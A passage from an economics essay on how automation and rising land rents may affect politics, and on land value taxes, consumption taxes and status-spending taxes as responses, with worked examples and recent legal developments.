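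For each precinct, the study compared the change in the party's vote share from one election to the next with the change in house prices. This removes the effects of lasting differences between precincts, such as being rural, and of anything that affected the whole country in an election year. Where the price of a square meter rose by 10,000 kroner (about €1,350) more than elsewhere, the change in the party's vote share was about 3 percentage points lower. Controls for immigration, unemployment, income, education and types of job hardly changed the estimate.

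Prices fell 15 percent after inflation in the worst-performing tenth of precincts and doubled in the best-performing tenth. The two groups supported the party about equally at first but were almost 10 points apart by 2015. Price changes did not predict earlier changes in the vote, so areas where prices did poorly were not already moving towards the party. The result also held within greater Copenhagen, which has no countryside, and in places where few people moved in or out.

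The design can't explain why the party's national vote share rose from 7 percent in 1998 to 21 percent in 2015. Danish house prices rose strongly over the same years, but support for the party grew least in the booming areas, the opposite of what we would expect if high prices by themselves drove people to populists. The places that fell behind were not especially poor. Unemployment was about the same in the most expensive and cheapest tenths of postal areas, and median income differed by only €6,000.

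The gap in wealth was far larger. Someone who bought a median house in central Copenhagen in 1998 had gained €400,000 after inflation by 2015, while a buyer in Næstved, an hour's drive away, had gained €2,400. The Næstved owner had not lost money, but moving to the capital now cost her almost €400,000 more, and the price gap showed everyone in town how much less buyers valued the place. Ansell and colleagues suggest that all of these effects matter politically, and that right-wing populists benefit because they talk about the standing of neglected places more than left-wing parties do. They found no similar shift towards socialists or social democrats.

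In surveys, the estimated effect was 3.3 points for owners and 2.5 for renters, a difference too small to be reliable. Danish law limits how much landlords can raise rents, so rising prices threaten tenants less there than elsewhere. House prices and populist votes were related in Sweden and Finland much as in Denmark, but the link was weaker in Norway, where the populist party had been in parliament for decades and in government since 2013.

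Adler and Ansell (2019), in *Housing and populism*, found a similar pattern in single elections in Britain and France. In England and Wales, a district where homes cost about 2.7 times as much gave the campaign to leave the European Union 19 points less of the vote in 2016, or 14 points less after allowing for pay, age, migration and other differences. The price of housing alone accounts for 44 percent of the variation between districts. Their survey data give these estimates of how likely people were to vote Leave:

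| Median local house price | Homeowners | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 59% | 54% |
| £750,000 | 37% | 44% |

In the 2017 French presidential election, people in a *département* where prices had risen 20 percent in ten years were 6 percentage points less likely to vote for Marine Le Pen than people in one where prices had not changed.

These two studies are weaker than the Danish one because each compares places at a single moment. Expensive places differ from cheap ones in many ways that are hard to measure, from the jobs on offer to who chose to leave long ago. The British results also give less support to the idea of relative decline, because the growth in house prices since 1996 made no clear difference once Adler and Ansell controlled for price levels and other factors. The case that falling behind matters more than high prices therefore rests mainly on the Nordic data.

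High housing prices can also push tenants towards the radical right. Abou-Chadi, Cohen and Kurer (2025), in *Rental market risk and radical right support*, followed the same Germans over several years and compared each person's party preference with rents in their neighborhood. The University of Mannheim's *Steigende Mieten und ihre politische Dimension* (2025) reports that when the average local monthly rent rose by €1 per square meter, low-income tenants became up to 4 percentage points more likely to support the AfD, a radical-right party. Better-off tenants and owners became less likely to support it. Many of the low-income tenants had old contracts and their own rent had not risen, so the threat of having to move seems to have been enough to change their preference.

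British evidence is less settled. Dickson and Hobolt (2025), in *Inequality and Support for Right-wing Populism in Britain*, estimated the value of some 14 million homes and measured how unequal values were within each electoral ward. A one-standard-deviation increase in that inequality went with a 2 to 5 percent rise in the vote for the UK Independence Party and, later, Reform UK. *Revisiting housing and populism* finds that tenants in social housing were more likely to vote for Reform in areas where many people had insecure housing, but no evidence that local prices affected whether owners voted for Reform. It suggests that earlier studies may have left out something that affects both prices and votes.

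An automation boom could simultaneously create discontent among homeowners in some places and poorer tenants in others. Hornbeck and Moretti found that when one American city becomes more productive, rents fall slightly in the places people leave. Tenants there gain, but the Danish evidence suggests that owners whose homes fall behind in value become more open to populists. In the booming city, owners are content and poorer tenants feel threatened, as in Germany. None of these studies measures whether a government became less stable, and voting for an opposition party is a normal part of democracy.

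### Governments that don't need workers' taxes

Many governments get most of their money from taxing people who work, which gives citizens some bargaining power. A government that sells oil can manage without those taxes. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and hand out favors, so that few people demand a say in government. He suggested it also pays for police and soldiers to suppress those who do. Oil can also make a country richer without the spread of education and skilled jobs that helps people organize.

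Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing oil states with other states proves little. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there in 1938. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, some as far back as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil, gas and minerals. They found no such effect, and in some tests resources seemed to help democracy.

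Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil's political effect changed during the long period that Haber and Menaldo studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran the oil industry in most developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalized the industry and collected the rents themselves. Using the same data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980. This makes sense, because oil can free a government from depending on taxes only if the government receives the money. But starting around 1980 leaves only a few decades of evidence, and in those years the end of the Cold War brought democracy to many countries without oil.

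Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument to AI, starting from a government's motives for spending on its people. Suppose a school costs the state 120,000 for each pupil and adds 500,000 to the pupil's lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the state gets back 150,000, more than it spent. If machines do most jobs and schooling adds only 100,000, the state gets back 30,000. Drago and Laine expect governments to get most of their revenue from companies that own or use AI, and to invest in data centers and power plants. They think companies, for the same reason, will stop hiring people. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, adds that AI would also make those already in power more effective and harder to dislodge.

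Their strongest evidence is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which they take from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 each country had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person per year, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. Oman's sultan faced rebels and bought support with public services, while the rulers of Equatorial Guinea felt safe enough to keep the money. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

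Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. About 30 percent of its government's revenue comes from oil, and its oil fund holds over $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when rich countries' revenues begin to look like those of the oil states, but Norway's already do, and it is among the best-governed countries in the world. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This should reassure existing democracies somewhat. Norway isn't a full test, though, because most of its adults still work, pay taxes and can go on strike.

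The argument also leaves out how much governments already spend on people who will never pay it back. Pensions and care for the old take a large part of the budget in most rich democracies, and politicians protect them because old people vote. Drago and Laine list power as a second reason for rulers to care about citizens, and their case depends on that reason failing too. It might fail in a dictatorship, but for a working democracy they would need to show how voters who lost their economic value would also lose their votes. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats such a breakdown of democratic institutions as an unlikely but serious possibility, alongside a future of great abundance.

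It is also unclear who would receive the rent. Oil earns a rent because cheap wells are scarce. If several companies sold equally good AI, competition would push its price down towards cost. Customers would then get most of the benefit, as Nordhaus found they did from productivity gains in American industry, and the rent would go to the owners of inputs that AI companies couldn't easily get more of, such as electricity, chips and connected sites. Drago and Laine themselves expect landlords and energy companies to make more money than ever. A government that taxed those owners would be no more dependent on workers than one that taxed AI companies, and it would have less reason to fear the tax base moving abroad.

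### Too many contenders for the top

The United States Senate has had 100 seats since 1959, while the country's population has nearly doubled. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, argues that such shortages of powerful positions are a main cause of revolutions. In 2010, after riots and protests had been declining for decades, he forecast growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years.

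Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out the model behind the forecast:

political stress = mass discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of the state

Mass discontent rises when wages fall relative to output per person, when more people live in cities and when more of them are in their twenties. The state is weak when it has large debts and few people trust it. Because the model multiplies the three parts, a 50 percent rise in each makes political stress 3.4 times as high.

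In Turchin's theory, a fall in wages relative to average output enriches the elite, which draws more people into it. Suppose half the population works, the wage equals average output per person, and the elite is 2 percent of the population and receives everything that workers don't. Workers then get half of all output, and each member of the elite gets 25 times the average. If the wage falls to 80 percent of average output, workers get 40 percent, and each member of the elite gets 30 times the average. The higher income attracts more people to the elite. Once it has grown to 4 percent of the population, each member gets only 15 times the average, and twice as many candidates compete for the same senior posts in government. Turchin argues that the losers have the education and money to lead the discontented.

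Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of protests and riots drawn largely from newspapers. Protests and riots both rose about tenfold in the United States after 2010, and Britain showed the same pattern. Peaceful demonstrations made up most of the increase, whereas riots had been more common in the late 1960s.

The forecast was right about the direction, but this is weak support for the model because the number of events started from a low point. France, Italy and Spain had a similar upswing, although Turchin and Korotayev had no full models of those countries, so something common to all five countries may have caused it, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the use of smartphones to organize protests. Turchin also believes violence follows a separate 50-year cycle that was due to peak around 2020, and a single rise in protest can't show which theory is correct.

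*The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023) tested the steps inside Turchin's model on American data. Turchin attributes falling relative wages to too many workers, but research that Georgescu cites found that the supply of labor explains about 11 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016, while automation explains 63 percent. The model also predicts that elite incomes should rise and then fall as the elite grows, but Georgescu found that they kept rising. Her measures of the elite, such as households earning over $150,000 and law students, are rough stand-ins for people who want to run the country. However, *Squeezed from the top* (Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) found that Turchin's theory fits the mass protests in Chile in 2019.

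Georgescu's objection does not make automation look any safer, because in her account machines caused the fall in relative wages that raises the model's stress score. But taken literally, the formula breaks down in an economy where machines do most of the work. It divides by the wage, so as wages approached zero, stress would rise without limit even if everyone lived comfortably on dividends. The theory's account of competition for posts is more useful for such an economy. If AI took over the junior work of lawyers and civil servants, many educated people would lose the careers they had trained for, while the number of ministers and judges would stay about the same.

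### One person's gain as another's loss

People are more likely to fight over shares if they believe that others' gains come at their expense. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed about 20,000 Americans for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023). They asked, for example, whether one ethnic group usually gets richer at the expense of others. People who agreed with such statements were more likely to want redistribution and affirmative action, but also less immigration, so zero-sum beliefs can go with policies of both the left and the right. A tenant who holds them may want higher taxes on landlords, fewer newcomers on her street, or both.

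Chinoy and colleagues also found less zero-sum thinking among people whose families had moved up in the world, or whose country's economy grew quickly while they were young. This suggests that an automation boom would calm people down, but in past booms most families also got bigger homes and better jobs. Zero-sum thinking is correct about well-located land and places in the top tenth. If growth made goods cheaper while competition for homes and rank got harder, young people might reasonably conclude that the whole economy is zero-sum. Nobody has tested which effect would be stronger.

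### Why homeowners resist building and taxes

About 57 percent of Danes and 70 percent of people in the European Union live in homes their household owns, so a policy that lowers land prices hurts a large part of the electorate.

*The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), by the economist William Fischel, explains homeowners' politics by the financial risk they carry. Suppose a family has 20,000 in savings and a house worth 400,000, on which it owes 300,000. Its net worth is 120,000, so a 10 percent fall in house prices would cost it 40,000, a third of its wealth. A shareholder can spread money over hundreds of companies, but a family can't spread the money in its house over many towns, and nobody sells insurance against a decline in the neighborhood. Preventing change nearby is the closest thing to insurance it can get. A new block of flats next door might well leave the price of the house unchanged,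 or even raise it, but a cautious owner will vote against the building because the price might fall.

Owners can have reason to oppose looser building rules even where the rules would make them richer, as Auckland's may have done for many of them. An owner would gain most if she alone could build. If everyone on the street may build, she faces more competition, as well as shade and noise. She can also vote locally, while most of the people who would have lived in the new flats live elsewhere.

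*How the Gentry Won* argues that American law has shifted in favor of existing owners since the 1970s. For most of the country's history, courts and legislatures had favored building and easy sale, even at the expense of existing owners. Zoning then became much stricter, and property tax changes such as California's Proposition 13 of 1978 protected long-time homeowners. The article also compares towns dominated by owners to cartels, which keep prices up by limiting supply. It acknowledges that some owners like their surroundings as they are and would oppose change even if doing so cost them money.

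Owners resist taxes on land rent for a related reason. If the government imposes a permanent tax of one-fifth of the rent on a site that sells for 25,000, buyers will pay only 20,000 for it. Today's owner bears the whole loss, including the value of taxes due long after she has sold. She may also have been counting on her home to support her in old age or unemployment. Ansell has found in surveys that homeowners become less supportive of redistribution and social insurance as their homes rise in value. If automation made wages less reliable while land prices rose, owners would have more reason to rely on their homes and to defend their value.

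Owners don't always vote together. Ansell writes in PoliticsHome that British homeowners were for decades about 20 percent more likely than renters to vote Conservative, but that the gap shrank as younger owners moved to Labour and older renters to the Conservatives. He thinks owners' united opposition to new building could also break up.

Owners also differ by age in how much they have gained. A couple who bought in 1985 has gained from decades of rising land prices, while a couple who bought last year has gained nothing so far. A new land tax would take the same amount from both.

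## Taxing land, other rents and status spending

Homeowners are divided over a land tax, but economists who disagree about most other things tend to favor it because it doesn't reduce the amount of land. Doucet, who promotes the tax, says economists' criticisms of it are mostly practical and political.

Suppose a landlord can add a storey to her building that would cost 10,000 a year and rent for 11,000. A tax of 1,500 a year on the storey would turn her profit into a loss, so she doesn't build it. The government collects nothing, and the people who would have lived there bid against other tenants for fewer homes. If the government instead taxes the site 1,500 a year, she owes the money whether she builds or not, and building the storey still adds 1,000 a year to her income. She can't recover the tax by charging more, because she was already charging as much as tenants would pay for that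 address, and there are as many competing sites as before.

This works only if the tax bill doesn't depend on what the owner does with the site. As Plummer (2010) notes, assessors have to value the land at its best current use, whoever owns it. The owner of a car park then pays as much as the owner of the office tower on an identical plot next door. The tax can't get homes built where zoning forbids them.

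### Capital and land in one formula

If machines do most of the work, wages can no longer provide much tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, asked what governments should tax in that case. One version of their model leaves out labor entirely:

output = A × K^γ × F^(1−γ)

K is the stock of machines and other capital, which savers can add to. F is a fixed factor such as land, and A is the level of technology. The elasticity of substitution is one, so capital always receives the share γ of output and the owners of the fixed factor receive the rest.

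Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 80 and land 20, and savers insist on the same after-tax return whatever the tax. A 20 percent tax on capital's income raises 16 at first. Savers then let the stock of machines shrink until machines are scarce enough to earn the old return after tax. If we ignore wear and tear, that leaves a third of the machines, an output of 41 and tax revenue of 6.6. A one-third tax on land rent raises about the same amount, and output stays at 100. Even landowners do better under the land tax, which leaves them 13.3. The tax on capital cuts their rent to 8.2, because fewer machines are using the land.

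The tax lowers output this much because capital does nearly all the work. If capital earned only a third of output, roughly as it does today, the same tax would lower output by about 11 percent. As automation raises capital's share, taxing machines lowers output more, and being able to tax land separately becomes more useful.

Korinek and Lockwood also prove that a consumption tax can tax land rent just as a land tax does. A constant consumption tax at rate c is equivalent to taxing both the rent of the fixed factor and people's initial capital at rate c/(1 + c). If the consumption tax is 25 percent, a landowner with 100 of rent can buy 80 of goods and pays 20 in tax, just as if the government had taken 20 percent of the rent. The tax does not change her return on savings. At 5 percent interest, she can buy 80 of goods now or 84 next year. A tax on interest would lower that return, which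 is why Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax.

A country with a value-added tax is therefore already taxing land rent without valuing any land. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could replace all its taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent, which by their formula is equivalent to a 27 percent tax on land rent. An unexpected rise in the consumption tax also reduces what existing savings can buy, so retired people who saved out of taxed wages would in effect be taxed twice.

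Consumption taxes can only go so high before people evade them or make more things at home. Once a government reaches that limit, Korinek and Lockwood's rule is to raise the tax on the fixed factor until

covariance (value of an extra dollar, amount of the fixed factor owned) = 0

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the covariance is negative as long as people with more land are generally richer. Taxing rent and sharing the money equally then does more good than harm. Suppose Anna has 20 in land rent and 40 from other sources, and Ben has 40 and no land. Their incomes are equal only if the tax takes all the rent. But if Anna has only 30 from other sources and Ben has 45, their incomes are equal at a tax of 25 percent, and a higher tax would leave Anna poorer than Ben. The right rate therefore depends on who owns the land, and may be lower in a country of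 small homeowners than in one of large estates.

### Things that only look fixed

Korinek and Lockwood suggest that other fixed factors may become important, including radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate. They warn that some factors are fixed only in the short run. The number of known rare earth deposits is fixed today, but companies spend money on exploration to find new ones, and a heavy tax would discourage that exploration.

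Profits from inventions can look like rent for a similar reason. Suppose ten companies each spend 10 on an AI project. Nine fail and one earns 120. The winner's profit of 110 looks like a windfall, but the investors as a group spent 100 and gained only 20. If the government takes half the winner's profit, the investors get back only 65 of their 100 and would have little reason to finance the next ten projects.

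A cash-flow tax solves this by treating spending and income alike. At a rate of 50 percent, the government refunds half of what all ten companies spend, or 50, and takes half of the winner's income, or 60. The investors put in 50 and get back 60, a return of 20 percent, the same as with no tax. Korinek and Lockwood think this symmetry is hard to achieve in practice, since governments have to pay companies that lose money. Norway does this for oil companies, taxing their profits at a marginal rate of 78 percent and bearing a similar share of the cost of dry wells.

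If tax officials can't tell capital from the fixed factor, they have to tax both at the same rate. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best common rate is higher than it would be without a fixed factor, but it still discourages some investment. Land is easier to tax separately because it already has a market price.

### The loss falls on today's owner

A yearly tax on the price of land works like an addition to the interest rate:

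price = rent / (interest rate − rent growth + tax rate)

For the site that rents for 1,000 and sells for 25,000, a 1 percent tax raises the denominator of the price formula from 4 to 5 percent. The price falls to 20,000, just as it did with a tax of one-fifth of the rent. A buyer at that price pays 200 a year in tax and keeps 800, which is 4 percent of the price. Adding 1 percent growth brings the buyer's return to 5 percent, the same as before the tax, so the seller bears the whole cost. If the government instead announces today that the tax will start in ten years, the price still falls immediately, to about 21,600.

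The tax also takes part of any later windfall. If buyers come to expect rent growth of 3 percent and interest rates don't change, the price of the untaxed site rises from 25,000 to 50,000, while the price of the taxed site rises from 20,000 to about 33,300, a gain roughly half as large. A land tax already in place when automation raises rents therefore gives the public part of the gain, while one introduced afterwards may fall on someone who has just paid the higher price.

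Forecasts of land tax revenue often leave out this fall in price. The Center for Land Economics, the group Doucet works for, estimates that California's land is worth $8.14 trillion. Miller (2026), in *California Is Chasing Wealth That Has Feet*, explains that the group added up the value of every parcel and checked the total against federal housing-finance data and past sales. California has about 39.5 million residents. If interest rates exceed expected rent growth by 4 percentage points, land at that price yields about $326 billion a year in rent, after the taxes owners already pay. A new tax would then raise the following each year:

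| Tax rate | Revenue per resident at today's prices | Land value after the tax | Revenue per resident after prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $520 | $7.7 trillion | $480 |
| 1% | $2,060 | $6.5 trillion | $1,650 |
| 2.5% | $5,150 | $5.0 trillion | $3,170 |
| 10% | $20,600 | $2.3 trillion | $5,890 |

Even a very high tax rate can't raise more than the rent itself, about $8,240 per resident. If the interest rate exceeds rent growth by only 2 percentage points, the same land prices imply half as much rent, and a 2.5 percent tax raises about $2,290.

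Miller proposes a tax of 0.25 percent to raise $20 billion a year, and the fall in prices hardly matters at that rate. He adds that about 1 percent would permanently pay for California's $87 billion health and human services budget. But after prices fall, 1 percent would raise about $65 billion, and covering the budget would take nearly 1.5 percent. The state would also have to amend its constitution, because Proposition 13 limits the general property tax to 1 percent of a property's assessed value.

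Miller's stronger point is that land can't be moved to avoid a tax. California's November 2026 ballot includes a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth. Six billionaires, together worth about $540 billion, moved their tax residence out of the state before the cutoff date, but any land they own in California stayed there.

### Trials in Denmark, Pennsylvania and Britain

Denmark's 2007 municipal reform is a good test of whether land taxes lower prices. It merged 271 municipalities into 98. Municipalities that merged had to adopt a single land tax rate, so some owners' taxes rose and others' fell for reasons unrelated to their own neighborhoods. Anne Kristine Høj, Mads Rahbek Jørgensen and Poul Schou found in *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (2018) that house prices changed by the full present value of the change in future taxes, if buyers discounted those taxes at 2.3 percent a year.

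At that rate, a permanent tax increase of 100 kroner a year lowers the price of a house by about 4,350 kroner. If buyers discounted at 1.5 percent, the drop was only about two-thirds of what the theory predicts, and if they used 4 percent, it was larger than predicted. The study is still good evidence that owners at the time of the change bore most or all of it. But it covers small changes in existing taxes, so it can't show what would happen if a government introduced a 2.5 percent tax all at once.

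Several Pennsylvania cities have used a split-rate tax, which charges a higher rate on land than on buildings. The economist Zhou Yang found that total property values rose in places that adopted it. Land values fell, but not drastically, and commercial property seemed to benefit more than homes.

The best-known case is Pittsburgh, which in 1979 and 1980 raised its tax rate on land to more than five times the rate on buildings. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in *The Impact of Urban Land Taxation* (1997), found that the yearly value of building permits was about 70 percent higher in the 1980s than in the previous two decades, while it fell in most comparable cities in the region. They attributed the boom mainly to a shortage of office space, but thought the land tax helped by raising revenue without increases in other taxes that would have discouraged building. That fits the theory that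 a land tax neither encourages nor discourages building. Pittsburgh dropped the split rate in 2001, after a countywide reassessment sharply raised many owners' assessed land values and therefore their tax bills.

The Hawaiian island of Kauai also taxed land more heavily than buildings until rising land values caused a tax revolt in the early 2000s. Schwartz describes in *Aloha to land value taxation and aloha to tax revolts* how the county council then cut only the tax on land, leaving land with a lower rate than buildings. In both places the tax lost support when land values rose quickly, which is also when it would raise the most revenue.

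Britain's land taxes ran into trouble with valuation. David Lloyd George's 1909 budget, enacted in 1910, included a 20 percent duty on increases in a site's value, payable when the site changed hands. It also put a yearly tax of a halfpenny in the pound, about 0.2 percent, on undeveloped land. To calculate future increases, officials had to estimate what every site in the country had been worth without its buildings on April 30, 1909. Owners disputed the valuations, a court ruled against part of the method, and the First World War interrupted the work. Parliament repealed most of the duties in 1920, by which time they had cost far more to administer than they had raised.

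A duty on increases in land value suits an automation boom in principle, because it spares owners who haven't gained anything. If the 25,000 site doubled in price, a 20 percent duty would take 5,000 of the 25,000 gain. But an owner can put off paying by not selling, and the government needs a reliable valuation of the land before the boom begins.

### Valuing the land, and owners with little cash

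In a built-up city few empty plots come up for sale, so assessors often estimate the cost of the building and subtract it from the price of the whole property. If a house sells for 500,000 and the assessor values the building at 300,000, the land is valued at 200,000. If the building estimate is off by 10 percent, the land estimate is off by 15 percent, and so is the tax. Identical plots on a street should have the same value, so assessors can average out some of these errors.

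Governments also leave valuations unchanged for years because new ones make people angry. England still bases its council tax on what homes were worth in April 1991. Miller (2026), in *Property tax reform takes center stage*, estimates that California assesses property at 44 to 60 percent of its real worth, because Proposition 13 holds down the assessed value until a property sells. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, last reassessed property in 2012. A court ordered it to do so again in August 2026, according to Miller. A land tax based on such valuations charges neighbors very different amounts for similar plots.

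Even an accurate bill may be too high for someone with a valuable site and a small pension. One solution is to let the tax build up as a debt on the property until the owner sells or dies. If a site is worth 400,000 after the tax and its value grows 1 percent a year, an owner who defers a 1 percent tax for 20 years at 3 percent interest will owe about 117,000 on a site worth about 488,000. British Columbia lets many homeowners aged 55 and over defer their property tax in a similar way. Deferral lets the owner stay in her home, though her heirs receive less.

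Mortgages are a more serious obstacle to a high tax. Suppose that land makes up half the value of the 400,000 house in the earlier example, whose owners have a 300,000 mortgage and a net worth of 120,000. A 1 percent land tax would cut the land's value to 160,000 and the family's net worth to 80,000. A 2.5 percent tax would cut their net worth to about 43,000. If the government taxed away all the land rent, the house would be worth 200,000, which is 100,000 less than the mortgage. Banks across the country would then hold loans backed by too little property. For this reason, Progress and Poverty's *Land value return is needed, pragmatic, and achievable*, which supports the tax, warns against introducing a full tax overnight and recommends gradually raising the share of property tax that falls on land.

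A slow increase in the tax gives households time to pay down their loans. Prices still fall, because buyers will respond to the whole schedule as soon as they believe it.

### Who pays when taxes move from buildings to land

Most current proposals keep a city's total revenue the same and change how much each owner pays. Suppose land makes up 30 percent of all property value in a city, and every owner pays 1 percent a year. The council then taxes land at four times the rate on buildings, which works out at about 2.1 percent on land and 0.53 percent on buildings. Owners of properties worth 200,000 would pay:

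| Property | Land's share of its value | Tax before | Tax after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New house on a cheap plot | 20% | 2,000 | 1,680 |
| Small old house in a popular district | 50% | 2,000 | 2,630 |
| Car park | 100% | 2,000 | 4,210 |

An owner's bill rises if land makes up a larger share of the property's value than it does citywide. Whether the poor gain depends on where they live and in what kind of building. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), an American research group, concluded in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Land Value Taxes* in November 2026 that a land value tax can be progressive, meaning that it takes a larger share from the rich, but that this requires careful design and may involve trade-offs between groups of taxpayers. ITEP also noted that much of the recent interest comes from people who want denser building, rather than from governments looking for revenue.

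Estimates differ widely between cities. *From the Ground Up*, produced with the Center for Land Economics, models taxing land in Cincinnati at four times the rate on buildings, but only for the city's operating levy. The Center estimates a median tax cut of about 17 percent in the lowest-income neighborhoods. It also found that the median owner of a single-family house in Spokane, Washington, would pay about 4 percent less, while taxes on vacant land and surface parking would more than double.

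*Chicago*, a model of that city, gives nearly the opposite result. When land is taxed at 2.5 times the rate on buildings, taxes rise on vacant land and housing and fall on commercial, industrial and parking sites. Much of this probably comes from how the model assesses property rather than from the higher rate on land. Cook County counts 25 percent of a commercial property's value for tax but only 10 percent of a home's. The model uses full market value for both, which ends a large discount for homeowners. A city that kept the discount would get a different result.

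These models also hold property prices and building fixed. If the owner of a car park sells it to a builder, the owners of the new flats will pay tax too, and the extra homes may lower rents nearby. The Cincinnati figure measures owners' tax bills, but poor tenants pay no property tax directly and may wait years for lower taxes on buildings to produce more homes and lower rents.

### The law in late 2026

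In the United States, only Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Virginia let some cities tax land and buildings at different rates, ITEP reports. Virginia's *Chapter 100* (2026), which became law on April 6, lets the councils of eight cities, including Richmond, Charlottesville and Newport News, tax buildings at a lower rate than land, but not at zero.

The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 607* (2026) applies to Louisville. The governor vetoed it on April 13, and the legislature overrode the veto the next day. The law defines land as the surface of the earth and its natural resources. It classes buildings, crops, grading and landfill as improvements, much as Ricardo separated the soil from barns and drains.

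The Kentucky General Assembly also required the existing homestead exemption, which reduces the taxable value of homes owned by elderly or disabled people, to be subtracted from the building's value first. A $50,000 exemption saves an owner $250 a year on a building taxed at 0.5 percent, but would save her $1,000 on land taxed at 2 percent. The city council approved separate categories for land and buildings in July but hadn't yet set separate rates. According to Miller's August update, the office that sends out the bills may not be able to charge two rates until it replaces its software.

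Baden-Württemberg, a German state of about 11 million people, has gone further. Germany's constitutional court ruled the old property tax unconstitutional in 2018 because it relied on outdated valuations. Since January 2025 the state's tax has depended on the area of a plot and the standard price of land in its zone, as the municipality of Achstetten explains in *Informationen zur Grundsteuerreform*. Buildings don't count towards the value, although plots used mainly for housing get a 30 percent discount. A 500-square-meter residential plot in a zone priced at €800 per square meter has a land value of €400,000. The state's base rate, 0.091 percent after the discount, gives €364. If the municipality then applies a multiplier of two, the owner pays €728 a year, or 0.18 percent of the land's value. At such rates the tax can have only a small effect on land prices.

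Two owners challenged the method. PwC's *Supreme Tax Court* (2026) describes one case, in which tax officials valued an entire 1,100-square-meter plot in Karlsruhe, with a two-family house on it, at the standard price. The owners argued that this ignored differences in how parts of a plot can be used. The Bundesfinanzhof, Germany's highest tax court, rejected their complaints in a ruling announced on May 20, 2026 (*Landesgrundsteuergesetz Baden-Württemberg ist nicht verfassungswidrig*). The standard price makes the tax cheap to administer, but it didn't prevent disputes. The Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4277* (2026) cites a broadcaster's report of more than 1.4 million objections to the new tax in Baden-Württemberg.

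Supporters of a land tax in Britain and South Korea have gained sympathetic leaders but so far no new laws. Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in 2026, had long supported the tax. Lee Jae Myung, elected president of South Korea in 2025, had earlier proposed a national tax on landholding to pay for a basic income. Doucet wrote in September 2026 that it remained to be seen how ambitious either government would be. *Opportunity for Land Value Tax in New Zealand* (Hoskins 2026) reports that New Zealand's Opportunity Party won seats in parliament on November 7 with a program that included a land value tax.

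### A tax on the race for rank

A land tax leaves the number of sites unchanged, whereas a tax on status spending is meant to make people buy less. When a household builds a larger house partly to outdo its neighbors, the neighbors lose some of what it gains, and the household ignores that loss when it decides what to build.

The size of the tax that corrects this follows from the degree of positionality, or the share of the value that comes from rank. Call it a, and let v be what the last unit is worth to its buyer. If the buyer's gain in rank is matched by an equal loss to others, the unit is worth only (1 − a) × v to everyone together. It is worth making if that is at least the cost, so v should be at least cost / (1 − a). But with a tax at rate t, the buyer stops where v equals cost × (1 + t). These two conditions agree if

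t = a / (1 − a)

If a quarter of the value comes from rank, the tax is 33 percent. If half does, it is 100 percent.

Suppose each household on a street values an extra room at 10,000 a year, half of it because the house would then be bigger than the neighbors'. The room costs 8,000 a year. Every household builds one, nobody ends up with a bigger house than the neighbors, and each has paid 8,000 for a room worth 5,000. With a 100 percent tax the room costs 16,000, so these households don't build it. A large family that values the room at 20,000 still does, and it should, because the room is worth 10,000 to the family apart from any gain in rank, which is more than the 8,000 it costs before tax.

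With the averages from the survey of Costa Rican students, the formula gives a tax of 127 percent on housing and 69 percent on insurance. These numbers are not a sound basis for setting tax rates, because the students differed so widely that a single rate would be too high for many and too low for others.

The formula also applies only where people can produce more of the good. The number of homes on the best street is fixed, so competition for them raises their price without using up materials or labor. Taxing them transfers part of the rent to the government and doesn't change how many families live there. But a bigger kitchen or more hours with a tutor uses up materials or labor, and a tax can prevent some of that waste.

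### Robert Frank's tax on spending

Officials could not easily set a separate tax for every good according to how much status it confers. In *Luxury Fever* (1999), the Cornell economist Robert Frank proposed taxing a household's total spending instead. Families would report their income and what they saved during the year. Their taxable consumption would be their income minus their savings and a large tax-free allowance, and the tax rate would rise steeply with it. A family that earns 300,000, saves 100,000 and has an allowance of 30,000 would pay tax on 170,000.

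Frank expects the very rich to lose little from this tax. If a top rate of 100 percent made a 200,000 extension cost 400,000, a couple might build a 100,000 one instead and still spend 200,000 in total. Their friends, facing the same tax, would also scale back, so the couple's house would keep its rank. The government would have 100,000 to spend on something else.

One objection is that the tax treats envy as an injury that deserves compensation. Someone who buys a fine house has taken nothing from his neighbors, and taxing him for their envy may encourage it. Frank replies that much of the harm isn't envy, as when families compete for homes near good schools. His reply is convincing for housing and education but less so for watches and yachts.

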